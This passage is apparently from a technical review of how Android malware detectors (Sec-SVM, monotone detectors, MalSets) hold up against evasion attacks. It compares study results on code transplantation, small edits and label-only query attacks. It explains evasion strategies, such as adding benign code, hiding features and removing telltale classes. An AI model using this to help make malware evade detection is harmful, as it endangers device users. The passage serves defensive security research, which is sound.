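A designer who can't estimate effort can look at which features have already been changing in malware. *Robust Machine Learning for Malware Detection over Time* (Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues, 2022) used this information to bound some weights. The aim was to slow the loss of detection as apps change over the years, and the detector was not tested against targeted evasion.

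The average malware score in a given month is the constant b plus, for each feature, its weight times the share of that month's malware that contains it. If mⱼ is the monthly change in that share for feature j, the feature moves the average score each month by

δⱼ = wⱼ × mⱼ.

Angioni and colleagues estimate mⱼ by fitting a straight line to the monthly shares. A negative δⱼ means the feature is moving malware towards the threshold, either because it has a negative weight and is becoming more common in malware or because it has a positive weight and is becoming rarer.

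| Feature | Weight | Monthly change in share of malware | Monthly effect on average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Address www.google.com | −0.44 | +4.9 points | −0.021 |
| VIEW intent | −0.46 | +2.2 points | −0.010 |
| PACKAGE_ADDED intent | 0.70 | −3.2 points | −0.022 |
| Call to the DES cipher | 0.49 | −1.8 points | −0.009 |

Angioni and colleagues attribute these trends to malware authors who add harmless-looking features and drop suspicious ones. That would be a slow version of the good word attack. But the address of Google or Facebook may also become more common because malware authors repackage newer apps or use newer libraries, and the trend alone isn't enough to tell these causes apart.

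Their detector, SVM-CB, caps the absolute weights of the 100 features with the most negative δⱼ. It minimises the hinge loss by gradient descent and clips those 100 weights after every step, much as Sec-SVM clips every weight. The other 465,508 weights are unbounded. Angioni and colleagues chose 100 by inspection, because the remaining features had δⱼ close to zero.

They used 116,993 benign and 12,735 malicious apps from 2014 to 2016, trained on the apps from 2014, and tested on each month of the next two years. The standard support vector machine (SVM) gave malware a negative average score after ten months, while the average score of benign apps barely changed. The table shows the share of malware each detector caught. It omits the last two months, which had too few samples.

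| Detector | At the start | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Standard SVM | 76.4% | 28.8% in month 16, 45.3% in month 21 |
| SVM-CB, cap of 0.8 | 69.4% | Slower decline, to 43.2% in month 22 |
| SVM-CB, cap of 0.2 | Below 70% | Mostly 50% to 60%, then 35.8% in month 22 |

Each detector used its own threshold, so differences in false positives could affect these figures. Angioni and colleagues also measured the area under the ROC curve up to 5% false positives. The standard SVM again started highest and fell below both versions of SVM-CB around the tenth month.

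The caps may not explain the whole difference, because SVM-CB also drops the squared-weight penalty and stops after 2,000 rounds of training. Of the 20 unstable features that Angioni and colleagues list, only two had weights above 0.8 in the standard SVM, yet the version capped at 0.8 started seven points lower. Training a detector the same way without caps would have shown how much of the change came from the training procedure.

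The rule also offers little protection against an attacker who knows the weights. It caps only the features that malware authors have already begun to change, so the attacker can start with the heaviest uncapped features.

### Weights that are never negative

If attackers can only add features, the designer can set every lower bound to zero. Let A be the set of features that an attacker adds to a sample x to get x′. Then

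f(x′) = f(x) + Σₖ∈A wₖ

≥ f(x), because every wₖ ≥ 0.

Malware that the detector flags therefore stays flagged, whatever the attacker adds. A detector with this property is monotone. The proof holds for any number of additions, so it also covers attackers who copy whole pieces of benign apps into their malware. It does not cover removals, so the designer still needs upper bounds to guard against them.

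The drawback is that no feature can count as evidence that an app is benign. A benign app that contains every feature of a malicious one therefore scores at least as high, so the detector can't flag the malware without also flagging the benign app.

Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026), in *More Is Never Less*, measured how much this reduces performance on 224,965 Google Play apps dated 2021 to 2024. An app counted as malware if at least two VirusTotal scanners flagged it, which was true of about one in ten. They trained each detector on the apps from 2021, then updated it every month with labels for 400 apps, in most cases those it classified with the least confidence. They report F1 scores for the 30 months from July 2022. F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of malware caught and the share of flagged apps that are malware.

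The standard linear SVM reached an F1 of 30.5%. Sec-SVM, with bounds of −0.5 and 0.5, reached 26.9%, and the same training procedure with bounds of 0 and 2 reached 23.6%. Ruling out negative weights lowered the linear detector's F1 by nearly a quarter. Herzog and colleagues also cite earlier work by Incer and colleagues on Windows programs, in which a monotone detector's detection rate fell by about 13%.

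Some loss may be unavoidable. As Herzog and colleagues report, Gimenez and colleagues proved that any detector robust to additions amounts to a monotone classifier applied to transformed features. The designer can still choose the transformation, and a better one may reduce the loss.

### How MalSets reduces the cost

Herzog and colleagues' detector, MalSets, treats an app as a bag of feature strings, such as the names of permissions. It builds on multiple-instance learning, in which a bag counts as malicious if at least one item is malicious. Jorgensen, Zhou and Inge had applied this idea to spam by splitting each email into segments, but a spammer could still lower a segment's score by adding words to it. In MalSets, each item is a single string, so an attacker can add items but can't dilute an existing one.

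MalSets computes the score in four steps.

1. A text encoder, which Herzog and colleagues leave unchanged during training, turns each string into a list of 3,072 numbers.
2. A small neural network turns that list into 200 values, φ₁(s) to φ₂₀₀(s), none of them negative.
3. For each of the 200 positions, MalSets takes the largest value that any string in the app produces.
4. It multiplies these 200 maxima by nonnegative weights v₁ to v₂₀₀ and adds a constant b.

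For an app with the set of strings S, the score is

f(S) = b + Σⱼ vⱼ maxₛ∈S φⱼ(s), with every vⱼ ≥ 0.

If one string has a value of 0.9 in some position, adding a hundred strings with values of 0.1 leaves the maximum at 0.9. Adding strings can raise a maximum but never lower it, so the score can't fall either. The constraint applies only to the 200 final weights, and the network that produces the φ values can still have negative weights.

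In an ordinary neural network on binary features, the first layer adds up positive and negative weights, so an added feature can cancel a suspicious one before the output layer. When Herzog and colleagues constrained only the output layer of such a network, their strongest attack still evaded it every time. Constraining all the layers stopped the attack, but F1 fell to 13.1%.

| Detector | F1, unconstrained | F1, monotone | Relative loss |
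|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | 30.5% | 23.6% | 23% |
| Boosted decision trees | 38.1% | 23.9% | 37% |
| Ordinary neural network | 37.5% | 13.1% | 65% |
| Maximum-based network, 10,000 strings | 42.9% | 35.0% | 18% |
| Maximum-based network, all strings (MalSets) | 48.1% | 38.4% | 20% |

None of the simulated attacks evaded a fully monotone detector, though the attackers could add up to 100 pieces of benign code to each app. MalSets scored higher than the unconstrained linear SVM, but almost ten points lower than its own unconstrained version.

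Using every string makes it less likely that a benign app contains all the features of a malicious one. Herzog and colleagues found this overlap for 32% of malware with a vocabulary of 10,000 strings, 14% with 100,000, and 3% with all strings. The text encoder can also process strings that first appeared after training, which a fixed vocabulary leaves out. However, a version with a fixed vocabulary of 100,000 strings and no text encoder reached an F1 of 40.5%, slightly higher than MalSets. Its confidence was less useful for identifying its wrong decisions.

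One control experiment bears directly on linear detectors. Herzog and colleagues replaced the maximum in step 3 with a sum, and F1 fell only from 38.4% to 36.3%. With a sum, the score becomes

f(S) = b + Σₛ∈S u(s), where u(s) = Σⱼ vⱼ φⱼ(s) ≥ 0.

This is again a linear detector with nonnegative weights, but a network computes each feature's weight from its text. It did much better than the linear SVM with nonnegative weights. With weights of either sign, the same detector reached 37.8%, so requiring nonnegative weights lowered its result by only 1.5 points. A linear detector can therefore exclude negative weights and lose much less than the SVM did. The experiment doesn't show which change helped most, because the text-based detector also used more strings, a different loss function and a different monthly update.

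MalSets has no guarantee against an attacker who removes or hides suspicious strings. Herzog and colleagues call such attacks feasible but do not test them. They also note that an attacker could contaminate the training data by adding malicious features to benign apps.

### Kernel machines

In most nonlinear detectors, the effect of adding a feature depends on what else the sample contains, so there is no single list of weights to cap. A kernel SVM scores a sample by its similarity to the training samples:

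f(x) = b + Σᵢ αᵢ yᵢ k(x, xᵢ), with every αᵢ ≥ 0.

A common choice for the similarity k is the RBF kernel. For binary features it equals exp(−γd), where d is the number of features in which the two samples differ and γ sets how fast similarity fades. Flipping one feature changes every d by exactly 1, and so changes each similarity by at most 1 − exp(−γ). One flip can therefore lower the score by at most

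(1 − exp(−γ)) × Σᵢ αᵢ.

This limit serves the same purpose as the largest absolute weight in a linear detector. With γ = 0.01, one flip changes each term of the sum by at most about 1% of its αᵢ. The total change can still be large if many training samples contribute. As with linear weights, the limit is informative only when compared with the scores of actual malware.

The kernel also determines how the detector treats samples unlike anything in the training data. As a sample gets farther from all the training data, its similarities approach zero and its score approaches b. An attacker can then evade the detector with malware unlike any known sample if b is negative, but has to make the malware resemble benign samples if b is positive. In their 2016 paper on secure kernel machines, Russu and colleagues argued that the choice of kernel is crucial for security. They also found that adjusting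 the kernel's parameters, along with the unequal error penalties they used for linear detectors, can make the boundary enclose the legitimate data more closely. They tested this on spam and PDF malware.

### Evenness of explanations

Melis and colleagues extended the evenness measures to nonlinear detectors by replacing the weights with explanations, which assign each feature a share of the responsibility for one decision. They compared three ways to compute these explanations.

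| Method | Relevance of feature i | In a linear detector |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Slope of the score with respect to feature i | wᵢ, the same for every sample |
| Gradient times input | That slope if the feature is present, otherwise 0 | wᵢ if present, otherwise 0 |
| Integrated gradients | Average slope on the straight path from an empty sample to x, if the feature is present, otherwise 0 | Same as gradient times input |

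As with the linear detectors, they computed E₁ and E₂ from these values and compared them with each sample's robustness to added features. For a given number of additions, robustness is e^(−ℓ), where ℓ is the detector's loss on the attacked sample.

The five detectors were logistic regression, ridge regression, a standard linear SVM, Sec-SVM and an SVM with the RBF kernel. Melis and colleagues trained each on 60,000 apps, once from the original Drebin collection and once from the 2014 to 2016 collection that Angioni and colleagues later used. On both collections, Sec-SVM detected slightly less unaltered malware than the others, but evading it took more than 20 added features on average. The table gives the correlation between robustness and E₁, computed with integrated gradients.

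| Detector | Apps from 2010–2012 | Apps from 2014–2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| Ridge regression | 0.47 | 0.18 |
| Standard linear SVM | 0.62 | 0.46 |
| Sec-SVM | 0.77 | 0.61 |
| SVM with RBF kernel | 0.89 | 0.88 |

On the newer apps, the relationship was stronger for the nonlinear detector than for any linear one. Melis and colleagues write that all the correlations on these apps were significant at p < 0.01, but their table shows weaker results for ridge regression. The plain gradient was not a usable guide, even for the RBF detector, where it varies from sample to sample. The correlation between its evenness and robustness was 0.04 on the older apps and −0.78 on the newer ones.

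In a linear detector, the evenness of features already present may predict resistance to added ones because malware with an even explanation also tends to have a high score before the attack. Demontis and colleagues found that the harmless features attackers add first are rare in malware. Adding the same ones to different samples therefore lowers their scores by about the same amount, and the samples that started with the highest scores stay flagged longest. Evenness would then predict robustness mainly because having many suspicious features tends to produce both a high score and an even explanation. Melis and colleagues did not compare evenness with the original score as a predictor.

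Evenness is also hard to compare across detectors. A Plankton app needed 31 added features to evade the RBF detector, although the explanation had an E₂ of only 0.26. The FakeInstaller app also needed 31 to evade Sec-SVM, although its explanation was far more even. On average, though, detectors with more even explanations caught more malware when attackers added between 1 and 50 features.

A designer can measure evenness quickly, because gradient times input needs one gradient per sample, while a full simulation of attacks on a nonlinear detector can take hundreds of thousands of steps. But Melis and colleagues tested only sparse attacks on binary features, by attackers who knew the detector. They also split the apps at random, so their results don't show whether evenness predicts robustness for malware newer than the training data. They suggest, but have not tried, adding a penalty for uneven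 explanations to the training objective. The penalty could make explanations more even without making the detector harder to evade, so the designer would still have to simulate attacks.

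## When one edit to an app changes many features

The inequality behind Sec-SVM counts changed features. This count equals the number of edits only if each edit changes one feature, but an attacker who copies working code from a harmless app into malware changes many features at once.

### From vectors back to working apps

Demontis and colleagues ran their targeted attacks on Sec-SVM in feature space, without building matching apps. A real attacker works in problem space, on the app itself, and can't invert the feature extractor, because many different apps share the same vector and some vectors belong to no working app. An attacker who has found the ideal vector still has to find an app whose vector is close to it.

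In *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues examine what gets in the way. Suppose an attacker wants to add one API call to the vector. The code that makes the call needs valid parameters and the classes that supply them, and these can bring in Drebin features of their own. Pierazzi and colleagues call such unplanned changes side-effect features. If δ lists the changes the attacker wanted and η lists the side effects, the altered app has the vector

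x′ = x + δ + η.

The attacker chooses δ to lower the score. The side effects depend on what the code needs, so they can lower the score further or raise it. They are also hard to predict, because the same code can have different side effects in different apps.

Pierazzi and colleagues set four conditions that an altered object must meet and designed an attack on Android detectors to meet them.

| Condition | How their attack meets it |
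|---|---|
| The attacker can make the edit automatically | It adds code from benign apps and removes nothing |
| The malware still does what it did before | The added code sits behind a test that always fails, so it never runs |
| The app looks real to a person who inspects it | All the added code comes from real apps, except for the tests that guard it |
| Routine clean-up doesn't undo the edit | Static analysis can't easily tell that the tests always fail |

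They also prove that a problem-space attack can succeed only if a feature-space attack can. Any working app that evades the detector has a feature vector, and changing the original app's vector into that one is a successful feature-space attack. A detector that withstood every feature change a valid edit can cause would therefore also withstand attacks that modify real apps.

The proof requires the simulated attacker to have at least as much freedom as the real one. Herzog and colleagues call feature-space attacks a theoretical upper bound, since not every feature vector corresponds to a working app. But researchers often limit how many features the simulated attacker may change. Pierazzi and colleagues cite an attack by Grosse and colleagues that may change at most 20. A real attacker who transplants code can exceed such a limit, and then the simulation is no longer an upper bound.

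### What one transplant does to a capped detector

Suppose a designer caps all weights at 0.5 in absolute value and a malicious app scores 2.8. An attacker who changes one feature at a time needs at least six changes, because five bring the score only to 0.3. The attacker now finds a piece of benign code that carries eight usable features with weights of −0.5 and two harmful ones with weights of 0.5. Adding it changes the score by

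8 × (−0.5) + 2 × 0.5 = −3,

which brings the app to −0.2. The attacker has changed ten features instead of six, but with one edit instead of six.

The gain depends on what the app already contains, since adding a feature twice has no effect. If the malware already has the two harmful features, the same piece lowers the score by 4. If it already has five of the eight usable ones, the piece lowers the score by only 0.5.

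If m is the largest number of new features with negative weights that one edit can add, an edit that only adds features lowers the score by at most m × |w₍₁₎|. Evasion then takes more than

f(x) / (m × |w₍₁₎|)

edits. With m = 1 this is the earlier bound, which gives at least six edits for this app. With m = 8 it allows a single edit to be enough. The designer's cap limits |w₍₁₎|, but the attacker can raise m by choosing larger pieces of code.

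Flatter weights may not help at all if the features that share the weight usually come together. Suppose a popular code library puts ten strings into every app that uses it. One detector gives one of these strings a weight of −2 and the others zero, while another gives each of the ten a weight of −0.2. An attacker who adds strings one by one can lower the first detector's score by 2 with one string, but needs all ten to do the same to the second. Copying the whole library lowers both scores by 2 at once. To slow down an attacker who does this, the designer would have to spread the weight over features that come from different pieces of code.

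Separate limits for positive and negative weights could help more. With a lower bound of −0.1 and an upper bound of 0.5, the piece in the example changes the score by 8 × (−0.1) + 2 × 0.5 = +0.2, so the app looks slightly more malicious. The attacker would need pieces with few harmful features, or more pieces. Monotone detectors have no negative weights for the attacker to use. The 2017 study probably used separate limits like these, but Pierazzi and colleagues used one limit for the absolute value of every weight (0.25 in their main text, 0.2 in an appendix). Their results therefore don't show how well a Sec-SVM with unequal bounds resists transplanted code.

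### The transplantation study

Pierazzi and colleagues used 152,632 benign and 17,625 malicious apps dated from January 2017 to December 2018. An app counted as benign if no VirusTotal scanner flagged it and as malicious if at least four did. They randomly assigned 66% of the apps to training and 34% to testing. A split by date would have mixed the effect of the attack with the detector's usual decline in accuracy on newer apps. They also considered the random split harder for the attacker, because the test malware resembles the training malware.

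The attacker has perfect knowledge of the detector. For each of the 500 features with the most negative weights, the attacker takes code containing that feature from five benign apps and discards any piece whose features add up to a malicious score. The attacker uses the same set of remaining pieces for all the malware, ranking them for each malicious app by how far they would lower its score and selecting them in that order until the predicted score is low enough.

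Pierazzi and colleagues tested a standard support vector machine (SVM) and Sec-SVM against two attacks that differ in when the attacker stops. In the low-confidence attack, the attacker stops as soon as the score is below zero. In the high-confidence attack, the attacker continues until the score is well inside the range of ordinary benign apps, which leaves a margin for error.

Before any attack, the standard SVM caught 5,330 of 5,952 malicious test apps, and Sec-SVM caught 4,108. Sec-SVM thus missed 1,844 malicious apps, about three times as many as the standard SVM, and attackers would not need to change any features in those apps to evade it. Convergence problems in training explain part of the gap between the detectors, which may also have flagged different shares of benign apps. Still, the gap is far larger than the small loss in the 2017 study.

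Herzog and colleagues write that the attack produces an evasive variant of every malware sample in all four configurations. Pierazzi and colleagues' original claim is narrower, because they altered only malware that the detector had caught, and their success rate excludes apps for which FlowDroid, the research tool that inserts the code, reported an error.

| Detector and attack | Malware caught before the attack | Transplants without tool errors | Evasion among these |
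|---|---|---|---|
| Standard SVM, low confidence | 5,330 | 89.5% | 100% |
| Standard SVM, high confidence | 5,330 | 85.0% | 100% |
| Sec-SVM, low confidence | 4,108 | 80.4% | 100% |
| Sec-SVM, high confidence | 4,108 | 73.3% | 100% |

Pierazzi and colleagues attribute the errors to bugs in FlowDroid, not to a theoretical obstacle. That seems right, but in the low-confidence attack the failure rate was 10.5% against the standard SVM and 19.6% against Sec-SVM. This is probably because evading Sec-SVM meant inserting more code, which gave the tool more chances to fail. Flatter weights did stop some attacks that used this tool, but an attacker with better software would fail less often.

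### More features, but not much more work

Sec-SVM forced the attacker to add more features, on average more than 50 per app, so it was more robust by the measure used in 2017. The other measures changed much less. Inserting the code took less than 100 seconds in most cases and never more than 2,000 seconds, and the average was below two minutes even against Sec-SVM. Pierazzi and colleagues also compared statistics of the altered apps with those of benign ones and found little difference between apps made to evade Sec-SVM and apps made to evade the standard SVM. They conclude that counting changed features overestimates how robust Sec-SVM is.

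Most of the attacker's work is writing the program and collecting the pieces of code, which the attacker can then reuse for thousands of apps. Evading Sec-SVM instead of the standard SVM takes some extra computing time per app. Retraining the detector can make the collected pieces less useful only if the weights change substantially, and the attacker can collect new pieces with the same program.

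The two sets of attacked apps also differed, because each set included only malware that the detector had caught. Sec-SVM's 4,108 apps may have been the more suspicious ones, which would have needed more changes to evade either detector. Comparing the detectors on the apps that both caught would separate the effect of the weights from the effect of the sample.

Scano, Soi and colleagues (2026) come closer to such a test in *DroidBreaker*. They repaired the attack's published code and ran the low-confidence version on 100 malicious apps from 2018, against detectors trained on apps from 2014 to 2017. They compared it with their own attack, which makes much smaller edits, such as inserting a single web address or hiding a single API call. Both attacks evaded both detectors every time. The table gives the average number of changed features per app.

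| | Standard SVM | Sec-SVM | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transplantation, as estimated beforehand | 5.0 | 13.3 | 2.7 |
| Transplantation, in the finished app | 20.7 | 26.6 | 1.3 |
| Small edits | 1.0 | 6.2 | 6.2 |

The estimate includes the side effects of the chosen pieces but not the features that FlowDroid brings in with the classes those pieces depend on. These classes added about 16 features per app in attacks on the standard SVM and 13 in attacks on Sec-SVM. They did so regardless of the weights, and the extra features hid most of the difference between the two detectors.

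Sec-SVM makes the attacker change about six times as many features when judged by small edits, but less than a third more when judged by finished transplants. The first ratio is close to the 7.5-fold difference that Demontis and colleagues measured in feature space at a detection rate of 60%. The weights do not explain why the two ratios differ so much. The number of changed features depends on the attacker's tools as well as the detector, and it tracks the attacker's effort only when the attacker changes features more or less individually.

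Counting changed features can overestimate robustness, but it can also underestimate how much code the transplantation attack has to move. In feature space, one change was enough on average to evade the standard SVM. The transplanted apps had about 20 changed features. Averaged over both detectors, the transplants changed 913.5 components, such as API calls and strings, and made the apps 23.87% larger. The small edits changed 8.6 components and made the apps 0.17% larger.

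Scano and colleagues handle side effects by ranking edits instead of features. They build a matrix E with one row per feature and one column per possible edit. An entry is 1 if the edit adds the feature, −1 if it removes the feature and 0 if it does neither. For a linear detector, the product wᵀE gives the effect of each edit on the score. In their example, hiding the most suspicious feature also adds a feature whose positive weight cancels the gain. The net effect of that edit is 0, while another edit has a net effect of −0.5, so the attacker chooses the second one. Pierazzi and colleagues had considered such a calculation generally infeasible, but Scano and colleagues found that matching strings was enough to fill in the matrix for Drebin features.

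Sec-SVM limits the entries of w, but the attacker's gain per edit depends on the entries of wᵀE. A designer could try to limit those instead by capping the total weight of the features that one edit can change together. That would require a list of the edits an attacker might make, and an attacker can always combine smaller edits into a larger one. Neither study tests such a defence.

Scano and colleagues' attack can hide features as well as add them, so precision only partly explains its low counts. Hiding a feature with a large positive weight can replace several additions. Pierazzi and colleagues ruled out hiding code because antivirus companies often treat obfuscation itself as a sign of malware.

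### Apps that stop working

The more code an attacker adds, the more likely the malware is to break. Pierazzi and colleagues report that an earlier transplantation attack by Yang and colleagues failed after an average of ten or more modifications, which is probably too few to evade Sec-SVM. They expected their own method to avoid this problem because the code it adds never runs. They checked each altered app by installing and starting it on an emulator.

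Scano and colleagues had less success with the published code. It built 4 of 100 apps for the attack on the standard SVM and none for the attack on Sec-SVM. They traced the failures to a conflict between the always-failing tests and FlowDroid. With that fixed, the attack built all 100 apps and they installed without errors, but all 50 that Scano and colleagues went on to run crashed. FlowDroid had copied faulty versions of Android's own classes into them. Once Scano and colleagues removed these, all 50 ran, and 32 of them made the same monitored system calls as the original malware, according to their table of results. (Their text puts the number at 38.)

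These results weaken the claim that the attack produces thousands of working malware apps, but they offer little support for Sec-SVM. The faults were in the software, and two repairs removed most of them. Some may also have arisen because Scano and colleagues tested on an Android 11 phone instead of an emulator. An app that makes fewer of the monitored calls may still have its harmful function. With the small edits, 46 of 50 apps passed the same test.

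### Whether anyone would notice the larger edits

A detector that forces attackers to make large edits would still be worth having if defenders could spot those edits. There is little evidence on whether they can. Pierazzi and colleagues found that altered apps tended to have higher values in every statistic they checked when the target was Sec-SVM, but the vast majority stayed within the range that covers 99.7% of benign apps. That range is very wide, and they looked at one statistic at a time, so they could have missed apps that are unremarkable in each statistic but have a combination of values that hardly any benign app has. They call the comparison qualitative, and it doesn't include a detector trained to recognise transplanted apps.

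It is hard to detect a transplant from growth in size alone. A 24% increase is obvious to someone who has the original malware, but a defender usually sees only the altered app, and benign apps vary in size by far more than that. When malware is a repackaged copy of a popular app, the defender could compare it with the genuine app, but this would reveal the repackaging even without a transplant.

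Added permissions are easier to notice. In early trials, the transplants tended to add too many, so Pierazzi and colleagues let each piece add at most one new permission, and none that Android lists as dangerous. An attacker who ignores this limit may evade the linear detector but fail a simple check on permissions. The attack reached its 100% success rate even with the limit in place.

The classes that FlowDroid copied were another trace that a defender could have searched for, since an ordinary app has no reason to contain its own broken copy of Android's telephony class. Pierazzi and colleagues listed system libraries among the things that FlowDroid sometimes inserted by mistake, but they treated this as a source of errors, not as a clue for the defender. Removing the copies, as Scano and colleagues did, both makes the app work and hides the trace.

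An attacker who worries about size can switch to small edits, which evaded Sec-SVM just as reliably. However, some of the added components are manifest entries that the attacker has disabled, and the added API calls are in code that the app never reaches. A defender could have the feature extractor skip both. Transplanted code is designed to survive such filtering, but adding it changes hundreds of components. Neither study measured how many apps such a filter would catch, or how often it would discard features that a benign app legitimately contains.

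## Query-only attacks and comparisons on newer Android data

Most attackers can't read a detector's weights, but many can submit an app and see the output. A query-only attack relies on this output, which may include the app's score or only a label, benign or malicious. EvadeDroid, by Bostani and Moonsamy, adds random pieces of benign code to malware and keeps those that lower the score. AdvDroidZero, by He and colleagues, also uses the score but arranges the possible edits in a tree and favours the branches that have worked. In *REPLICANT*, McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026) re-ran both attacks with 20 queries per app. EvadeDroid got 73.5% of malware past Sec-SVM and 84.0% past the standard support vector machine (SVM). AdvDroidZero got 53.6% past Sec-SVM and 73.5% past the standard SVM.

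REPLICANT, McFadden and colleagues' own attack, needs only labels and succeeds more often.

### Detection without an attack

McFadden and colleagues used the same 2021–2024 Google Play apps as the study of monotone detectors. They trained each detector on half of the apps from either 2021 or 2022 and tested it on later apps without updating it. They bounded Sec-SVM's weights between −0.5 and 0.5. The table gives F1 scores for detectors using 10,000 Drebin features. DRMD is a nonlinear detector trained by reinforcement learning, with rewards for correct decisions.

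| Detector | First month | Average over up to three years |
|---|---|---|
| Standard SVM | 81.7% | 25.8% |
| Sec-SVM | 78.7% | 24.7% |
| Random forest | 83.3% | 23.5% |
| Neural network (DeepDrebin) | 79.4% | 24.7% |
| DRMD | 76.8% | 36.0% |

The cap reduced performance by three points in the first month and by about one point over the whole period. Performance fell far more as the test apps got newer. Detectors trained on apps from 2021 missed 64% of the malware from 2022, 87% from 2023 and 95% from 2024, averaged over seven detectors and three feature sets.

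F1 doesn't show whether the cap led to more missed malware or more false alarms. Scano and colleagues report the two separately for detectors trained on apps from 2014 to 2017 and tested on apps from 2018. With all Drebin features, the standard SVM caught 84.9% of the malware and Sec-SVM caught 82.7%. Their precision figures imply that both flagged about 32 benign apps for every 100 malicious apps in the test set. At about the same number of false alarms, the cap lowered the detection rate by 2.2 percentage points.

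With only the 10,000 best features, the loss in detection was larger. The standard SVM detected 87.7% of malware and Sec-SVM detected 78.7%, so Sec-SVM missed over 70% more. Part of this gap comes from the threshold, because Sec-SVM also flagged about 12% fewer benign apps.

Scano and colleagues also trained detectors on apps from 2017 to 2019 and tested them on apps from 2020 to 2022. The standard SVM caught 77.3% of the malware in the test set, and Sec-SVM caught 75.4%. The published figures conflict on how many false alarms Sec-SVM raised. Its precision of 94% implies that it flagged about 1.2% of the benign apps, while its F1 of 85.1% implies about 0.4%.

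### Attacks that receive only labels

In McFadden and colleagues' main comparison, the attacker first uses the other half of that year's apps to train a substitute detector of the same type as the target. The attacker can then add pieces of code from benign apps and submit each altered app to the target up to 20 times. REPLICANT learns from the substitute which piece to add next and when to submit the app.

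They attacked only malware that all seven detectors had caught, so differences in evasion between detectors can't come from differences in the sample. The transplantation study lacked this control. But malware that every detector catches is probably easier to detect than most, and may take more changes to disguise.

The table gives the share of this malware that evaded each detector, averaged over three sets of features. The transplantation attack ranks the pieces of code by their effect on the substitute's score.

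| Attack | Standard SVM | Sec-SVM | Random forest | DRMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REPLICANT | 99.1% | 98.2% | 93.3% | 90.2% |
| Transplantation | 99.1% | 98.7% | 65.8% | 25.2% |
| EvadeDroid | 84.0% | 73.5% | 69.9% | 34.0% |
| AdvDroidZero | 73.5% | 53.6% | 72.1% | 14.5% |
| Random choices | 74.2% | 54.3% | 70.7% | 16.8% |

Sec-SVM resisted the weaker attacks better than the standard SVM did, but was only slightly better against the two strongest. Five attacks that McFadden and colleagues adapted from Windows malware fit the same pattern. The two best evaded Sec-SVM 94% to 95% of the time and the standard SVM 98% to 99% of the time. The bounds helped more against the other three, which chose their edits poorly. Those attacks evaded Sec-SVM 46% to 60% of the time and the standard SVM 71% to 77% of the time.

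Random choices worked less often against Sec-SVM than against the standard SVM. This is surprising, because evenly spread weights should help an attacker who has to guess, as they did in the spam experiments. A piece of code can carry several features, so a random piece may include a feature with one of the standard SVM's heaviest negative weights. Sec-SVM has no weights that heavy, so the attacker needs more pieces. Random code still evaded Sec-SVM more than half the time.

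Sec-SVM did much worse against the transplantation attack than the random forest, in which many decision trees vote. A linear detector gives a feature the same weight in every app, so an attacker who has ranked the pieces on a similar detector can use nearly the same ranking on the real one. In a random forest, a feature's effect depends on the rest of the app. REPLICANT chooses each piece based on what the app already contains, which may be why it lost much less effectiveness against the forest.

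These results depend on how the researchers labelled the apps. The main experiments used the same threshold of two VirusTotal scanners as the study of monotone detectors. With a threshold of four, REPLICANT and the transplantation attack always evaded both linear detectors, while random choices evaded the standard SVM in 91.0% of cases and Sec-SVM in 74.5%. McFadden and colleagues attribute the higher rates to better substitute models, trained on clearer labels, and to a larger set of malware that all the detectors caught.

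McFadden and colleagues worked out in advance how each piece of code would change the features, then simulated the attacks on the vectors without building the altered apps. Their evasion rates therefore assume that the pieces still work after transplantation. With the published transplantation code, they did not until Scano and colleagues repaired it.

### Attacks that receive scores

Scano and colleagues built real apps, but gave the attacker more information. Their attacker could see the detector's score after each of up to 40 queries, and could hide features as well as add them. The attack first uses six queries to measure how far each broad type of edit, such as changes to permissions or strings, moves the score. It then tries combinations of up to 300 edits and keeps refining the best ones.

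Scano and colleagues ran this attack and AdvDroidZero on 100 malicious apps from each test period. The detectors used all available features. For comparison, the researchers included MaMaDroid, a nonlinear detector based on sequences of API calls, but left it out for the newer apps, where it caught only 36% of malware even without an attack.

| Attack | Test apps | Standard SVM | Sec-SVM | MaMaDroid |
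|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small edits | 2018 | 94% | 96% | 100% |
| AdvDroidZero | 2018 | 84% | 89% | 93% |
| Small edits | 2020–2022 | 96% | 95% | Not tested |
| AdvDroidZero | 2020–2022 | 31% | 33% | Not tested |

Sec-SVM had no measurable advantage over the standard SVM, because differences of one to five points can easily be due to chance with 100 apps per test. In both periods, the small edits reached their final success rate against Sec-SVM within the first ten queries.

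In a sample of 50, 46 of the apps with small edits still behaved like the original malware, as did 28 of those altered by AdvDroidZero. Allowing for the apps that stopped working, Scano and colleagues estimate that the small edits produced working malware that evaded Sec-SVM in 88% of cases for the 2018 apps and 87% for the newer ones. For AdvDroidZero, the estimates are 51% and 19%.

### Why secret weights offer little protection

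An attacker who sees an app's score can measure how much an edit changes it without knowing any single weight. For example, if adding a piece of code lowers the score from 2.0 to 1.7, the attacker knows that the piece takes 0.3 off this app's score. If the next piece raises the score to 1.9, the attacker removes it.

A label carries much less information than a score, but an attacker with a good substitute can choose which pieces to add from the substitute and needs the label only to know when to stop. Suppose an app scores 3.0 and each added piece lowers the score by 0.4. An attacker who submits the app after every second piece gets three "malicious" labels, at scores of 2.2, 1.4 and 0.6, and passes on the fourth query, at −0.2. If tighter bounds halve the effect of each piece, the attacker needs 16 pieces instead of eight, but can submit after every fourth piece and still pass on the fourth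 query.

REPLICANT's attacker needed an average of only 3.6 queries per app across the seven detectors because it had already learned what to add. In Lowd and Meek's spam experiments, the spammer had to find useful words by querying the filter, and the search for the fewest changes typically took over 100,000 queries. A limit of 20 queries would rarely constrain REPLICANT's attacker.

Secrecy does help when attackers cannot get labels from the detector. McFadden and colleagues took apps that REPLICANT had altered to evade the substitute and presented them to the real detector without further changes. When the substitute and the real detector were of the same type, 59.4% of the malware evaded detection, averaged over all seven detectors, compared with 96.6% when the attacker could ask for labels. Including substitutes of other types and with other features lowered the rates to 43.3% without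 labels and 78.8% with them.

A defender can seldom hide all of a detector's outputs, because anyone who can run the scanner on their own phone can get a label. VirusTotal even shows anyone who uploads an app how many of its roughly 70 scanners flag it, and Scano and colleagues used this count as a score.

Hiding the weights forces the attacker to change more. In Scano and colleagues' experiments, attackers who saw only scores changed about 330 components per app, compared with 8.6 for those who knew the weights, because they applied edits in bulk and made little effort to remove unnecessary ones. But the apps grew by only 0.65%, and software made all the changes, so the number of changes is again a poor measure of the attacker's effort.

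### Limits on the number of changes

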